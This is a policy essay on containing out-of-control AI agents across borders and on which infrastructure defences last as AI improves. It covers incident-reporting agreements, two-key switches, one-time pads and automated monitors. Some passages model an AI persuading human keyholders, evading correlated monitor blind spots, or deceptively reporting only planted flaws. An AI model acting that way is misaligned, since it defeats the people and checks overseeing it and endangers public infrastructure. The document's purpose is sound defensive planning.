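The Conficker worm of 2008 checked 250 web addresses each day for instructions, using a formula to generate the addresses. Security researchers worked out the formula and registered the addresses before the worm's operators could. Microsoft, security firms, the body that coordinates internet names and several national registries, including China's, formed a working group to keep registering them.

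In March 2009, the worm's makers released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. Each infected machine tried 500 of them. If the group missed one address and the makers registered it, about 1% of the machines (500 ÷ 50,000) would contact the makers that day. The group persuaded registries worldwide to block the addresses, with no treaty and little help from governments. The group largely kept the makers from commanding the botnet, although some machines passed updates directly to each other and installed fake security software.

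The group never removed the worm. Hadi Asghari and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. To contain the worm, the group needed the cooperation of about a hundred registries, all of which had technical staff, but removing it depended on millions of owners, many of whom didn't know their machines were infected.

An agent that runs on rented servers has a similar weak point, because its copies need cloud companies to host them. Informal cooperation might contain such an agent too, as long as the companies are willing. But Conficker had no new way to receive orders unless its makers wrote one, and the working group had weeks to prepare for the larger version. An AI agent might find a new route the same day, so the companies need to know in advance what they are allowed to do.

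### Countries with no frontier developer

C suffers the damage, but it can't inspect the model or read its logs, and existing reporting laws don't oblige the developer to warn it. C needs a direct warning, the part of the logs that concerns its own systems, and a way to test its defences against the model. It doesn't need the model's weights for any of these. The developer could host the model and let a trusted institute, say in Singapore, run the tests for a group of countries.

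C has some bargaining power, especially if it acts with other countries. If AI services earn a developer $10 million a year in C, the developer may prefer to leave the market rather than accept C's conditions. If thirty such countries set the same conditions, the developer would risk losing $300 million a year. They could also make data-centre permits conditional on a 24-hour contact who can suspend an account.

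Rival blocs now compete for these countries too. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and 37 members of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia signed an American-led declaration in November and within days agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance. A country that both sides want can ask each to warn it about incidents.

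This leverage has limits. KJZZ reports that Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and such a ban would weaken one source of leverage if he imposed it. Market access also gives C no leverage over a developer that doesn't sell there, though that developer's test agents can still reach C's servers. C would therefore need a commitment from A's government that covers unreleased models, perhaps as part of a trade agreement.

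### A minimum agreement and a test of it

States could start with an agreement on AI incidents, similar to the 1986 convention and much smaller than a treaty on AI development. The table compares the convention with what such an agreement would need.

| | Nuclear accidents | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | An AI agent has probably entered another state's computers without permission, or is disrupting an essential service there |
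| Deadline | Immediately | Within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion |
| First message | Time, place and nature of the accident | Time, systems reached, the model if known, whether it is still running, and what the victim should do first |
| Recipient | States that may be affected | The victim's government and the organisation that runs the affected system |
| Follow-up | Regular updates | Updates, preserved logs, and an agreed check before anyone declares the removal complete |

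The most useful addition would be a temporary stop. If C sent evidence in an agreed form, B would have the cloud company suspend the named account for 72 hours and save a copy of the server. C would pay for the interruption if the suspicion proved wrong, which would discourage careless requests. The agreement should also state that a warning is not an admission of liability and restrict how the recipient may use the details. For military systems, states could at least promise to send each other a short message when an agent is out of control, with instructions for blocking it.

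A joint exercise could test whether states would act together, without waiting for a real incident. Organisers would place a harmless agent on a rented server in country B and let it disturb a decoy pump system in country C on an unannounced date. C's officials would see only their own logs and would have to persuade B to act. In some trials, a broken router would cause the disturbance, or B would receive a forged request to act against an innocent customer, so B couldn't succeed by approving every request.

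The organisers would measure the time from C's first call to the suspension and check whether the evidence survived. If B stopped the right account within six hours in 18 of 20 trials and rejected the forged requests, the true success rate would probably lie between about 68% and 99%. That would be good enough for C to build its emergency plan around the call. If lawyers in B caused most of the delay, the two governments should agree on the form of evidence before they spend money on better technology.

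The organisers should then repeat the exercise as a tabletop game in which A discovers that the agent came from its own secret military laboratory. Players who promptly warned C about a company's agent may hesitate to warn it about a military one. If they do, C should expect help with accidents at companies but shouldn't count on a warning about a lost military agent.

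## Do defences hold if the AI keeps improving?

A water utility that orders new pump controllers today may install them in two years and keep them for twenty. By then, its attackers will be using AI several generations newer than any its engineers planned for. A country that builds its resilience over years therefore needs to know which defences stay effective as attackers improve, and roughly how fast they will improve. That pace depends increasingly on how much AI speeds up AI research.

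### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

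Anthropic built this index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic's AI was grading its own contribution. The index measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of progress. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks without a model being finished any sooner, if other tasks were causing the delay.

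Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace of AI R&D, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supersedes that finding. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic's pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

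The estimate has several weaknesses. The benchmark consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that publishing this evidence could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to redact it, but outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgement.

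Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, based on the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected progress.

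The timing matters to country C. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low, but that those models may already have crossed the threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months late.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI progress won't necessarily keep accelerating just because research now goes twice as fast. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each doubling also takes 1.3 times as much research as the last because the easy ideas are gone. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the last (1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.87), and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, it takes 20% longer (1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2), and progress slows.

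METR's figure of 1.9 can't distinguish these cases, because it measures the present speed, not how much harder the next step will be. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting.

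There is some evidence that the work AI doesn't speed up limits how fast AI can improve. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who use Anthropic's best internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may be exaggerating, and they hadn't had that model all year. But even a real twelvefold gain can produce modest progress if it applies to only part of the work. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. That constraint would weaken if the company let AI review code too.

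### Months against years

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. The table compares this with the slower trend of doubling every seven months, using rough times for work at the utility.

| Work at the utility | Time needed | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
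| Installing a patch on half the machines | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Training operators to run the pumps by hand | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Segmenting the network | 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| Replacing equipment | 5 years | 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

The two trends differ by a factor of almost 90 after five years, and either could change, so these figures aren't a forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, but one of its scenarios has the doubling time returning to seven months. It also notes that METR's tasks cover only coding, which developers focus on. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which shortages of energy and chips make progress level off, though the company considers this unlikely.

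The ability to complete longer tasks isn't the same as the power to do harm. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. A 33,000-fold increase would bring that to about 260 years of full-time work. An agent that could do all that work in an afternoon would be a formidable programmer, but it still couldn't use software to open a valve that has no motor.

### Limits that don't depend on intelligence

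Some defences are like that valve, and two RAND studies from 2025 build a general argument on them. Geist and Moon looked for fundamental limits on what any AI can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose basing security on such limits, drawn from the difficulty of certain computations, information theory and the constraints of acting in the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

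Encryption is the clearest example of a defence that can hold as AI improves. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁴² years to try them all. If the attacker became 33,000 times faster, the defender could cancel out the gain by making the key 15 bits longer, since 2¹⁵ is about 33,000.

Nobody has proved that ordinary ciphers can't be broken by a mathematical shortcut, and a very capable AI might find one. In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's story, in which an AI tries to intercept a message, the defenders therefore use a one-time pad, which shifts each letter by a random amount that only the sender and receiver know. An intercepted four-letter message could as easily mean OPEN as SHUT, because some pad would produce each of them, so greater intelligence doesn't help an interceptor tell which was sent. But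 the pad must be as long as the message, and people have to deliver it secretly and never use it twice. That is practical for a few emergency orders but not for a city's internet traffic.

One physical defence is to require two people to restart a power station, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends for large energy systems. Engineers put two key switches in the circuit that feeds the starter motor, too far apart for one person to reach both, and different people hold the keys. The switches have no data connection, and current flows only while both are turned. An AI that controls every computer in the station can send the start command repeatedly without effect. A far more capable AI will also fail unless it can get somebody or something to the switches.

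This arrangement prevents an unwanted start but not an unwanted stop. If an attacker cuts the city's power, two missing keyholders will prolong the blackout. The designers therefore have to decide which state is safe for each machine. A chlorine pump is usually safer off, while a hospital's power supply is safer on.

### Getting round a sound lock

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to the RAND work, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and people can be tricked into revealing an encryption key. It adds that defenders would need years to check and recheck their systems, which they won't have if AI improves quickly.

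The objection is right about most systems as people build them. The supplier of the key switches might add a remote diagnostic link without telling the operators. After somebody loses a key, an electrician might bridge one switch with wire and leave it there. But such errors are easier to find in a simple device. An inspector can trace two switches and a cable by hand in an hour, but can't do the same for a chip with billions of transistors from a foreign factory. The argument from limits is therefore strongest for defences simple enough to inspect.

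A deeper objection is that people may be wrong about what the limits are. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) compares humans to a chimp that feels safe in a tree because it can't imagine ladders or helicopters. *The Power of Intelligence* treats even an AI with unlimited computing power as bound by physical law. They can both be right, because a helicopter doesn't violate gravity. The chimp's mistake was to assume that nobody could reach a height it found difficult to reach. A country should therefore trust a proof about one-time pads more than the fact that nobody has yet found a way past its firewall.

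**Persuasion** is harder to defend against, because the people who hold the keys can choose to use them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to charity is much easier than breaking a safety rule at a power station, so the study doesn't show that AI could talk a trained operator into turning a key. But we can no longer assume that AI is less persuasive than a skilled human.

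Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail and may expose the attacker, and that rules can require several people to agree. Suppose each station has two keyholders, and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each one. If they decide independently, it has a 4% chance of persuading both. An AI that tried this at 50 stations would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). But if half the failed attempts led to a report that put every other station on guard, its chance of succeeding before the first report would be about 8% (0.04 ÷ 0.52). Warning the other stations quickly therefore matters at least as much as choosing keyholders who are harder to persuade.

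The keyholders may not decide independently, though. If a forged order from the energy ministry has a 10% chance of convincing both at once, the AI's chance of success at one station rises from 4% to almost 14%. It would help if the two worked for different organisations and each confirmed the order face to face with someone they knew, since the AI might control the phones and screens.

The reply on the forum points out that an AI that developed a new kind of weapon wouldn't need to break anybody's encryption. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests monitoring equipment that could make such weapons, such as machines for genetic engineering. This relies on the same principle, because even a brilliant design for a pathogen is harmless until someone produces it. Countries would also have to agree on what to monitor, and one unmonitored laboratory could be enough to make the weapon.

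### Letting AI build and run the defences

If the attacker improves every few months, the obvious response is to let the defender's AI improve too. *Option control*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the hypothesis that only a superintelligent AI could stop another one. Countries will have to trust defensive AI if that is true, but they can choose where to trust it if simple physical limits also work.

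Anthropic's internal monitoring shows how automatic monitors could help. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. No human team could read everything, so without automatic monitors Anthropic would have to run far fewer agents or watch them much less closely. But this oversight fails if the monitors overlook the same things as the agents.

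Suppose two AI monitors each miss 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.25% of attacks. If a shared weakness accounts for three of those five percentage points, both miss about 3%, or 12 times as many. Monitors from the same developer are especially likely to share weaknesses, though monitors from different developers may share some too.

A defending AI that shared the attacking AI's goal would be worse than one that shared its blind spot, because it could ignore an attack on purpose. The Decoder reports that Anthropic worries about rare cases of misalignment compounding if AI designs its own successors. A defending model built this way could inherit the fault it is supposed to catch.

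During an incident, a government may also have to shut down the model that runs the defences. If one copy of the model is attacking a water utility, nobody will know at first whether to trust the copy defending a hospital. The US order in June took two Claude models offline for 18 days, and a hospital that relied on either one would have been without its main defence for that time. Operators should be able to switch to another developer's model and, for essential functions, to work without AI.

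Defensive AI is safest where people or simple software can check its work. A small program can reject a false mathematical proof, and a wrong report of a software flaw only wastes an engineer's time. Defenders would find it much harder to notice that an AI had found a flaw and not reported it. They could hide known flaws in the code and see whether the AI reports them, as DARPA's organisers did in their competition, though a deceptive AI might recognise the planted flaws and report only those. The AI also shouldn't be able to change the equipment that limits the damage. For example, it could recommend a chlorine dose at a water plant but not order a bigger pump, because the pump's size limits how much chlorine can enter the water.

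Some of this work can't wait until better AI can do it cheaply. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against leaving every problem to future AI, because some problems will arise before it is ready and some opportunities to prepare will close. Fitting new valves at the utility, for example, may take years.

### Sorting the measures

The sorting below assumes that attackers keep improving but still need people or machines to act in the physical world.

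| Prospect | Measures | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to last | Relief valves, undersized pumps, key switches with no data link, one-way links, offline backups, stocks of food and fuel | They work the same way however clever the attacker is |
| Need constant renewal | Patches, rules for segmented networks, AI monitors, identity checks, staff training, emergency contacts | The attacker, the equipment or the people keep changing |
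| Likely to fail early | Secret or obscure designs, old software without patches, spotting fraud by poor language, being too small to attack | They depend on the attacker's time or skill being scarce |

Even the lasting measures need maintenance. A relief valve can rust shut, and stored fuel goes bad. Physical switches will also protect less if capable robots become common, since a robot can turn a key. The utility could keep robots out of the control room, but it would have to decide to do so before it came to depend on them.

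Small utilities will probably lose the protection of obscurity first. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi expects AI to automate attacks on every kind of system, including the old ones that run critical infrastructure. Suppose a break-in at a small utility brings a criminal $5,000 on average. Criminals wouldn't bother if it took a human team $20,000 worth of work, but they would if an AI agent could do it for $500. This is another reason for utilities to disconnect old equipment they can't patch.

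### Freezing the defences and changing the attacker

Testers could find out which measures belong in which row by building a copy of a small water system and leaving its defences unchanged for two years. Every four months, they would let the newest AI agents attack it 60 times and record how each successful attack got through. They would test the one-way link, the key switches and the AI monitor separately, because one strong barrier can hide the weakness of another. Volunteers who had agreed to be deceived at some point during the test could play the keyholders.

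If none of the 60 attempts got past a measure, the testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate for those agents was below 5%. A measure that held for six rounds, while the length of the agents' tasks grew more than 30-fold, would be a sound investment for equipment that has to last twenty years. If the agents began to get past it in the third round, the utility could still use it but would need to budget for replacing it every year. If they got through mainly by persuading the keyholders, the utility should spend money on better rules for confirming orders before it buys a stronger switch.
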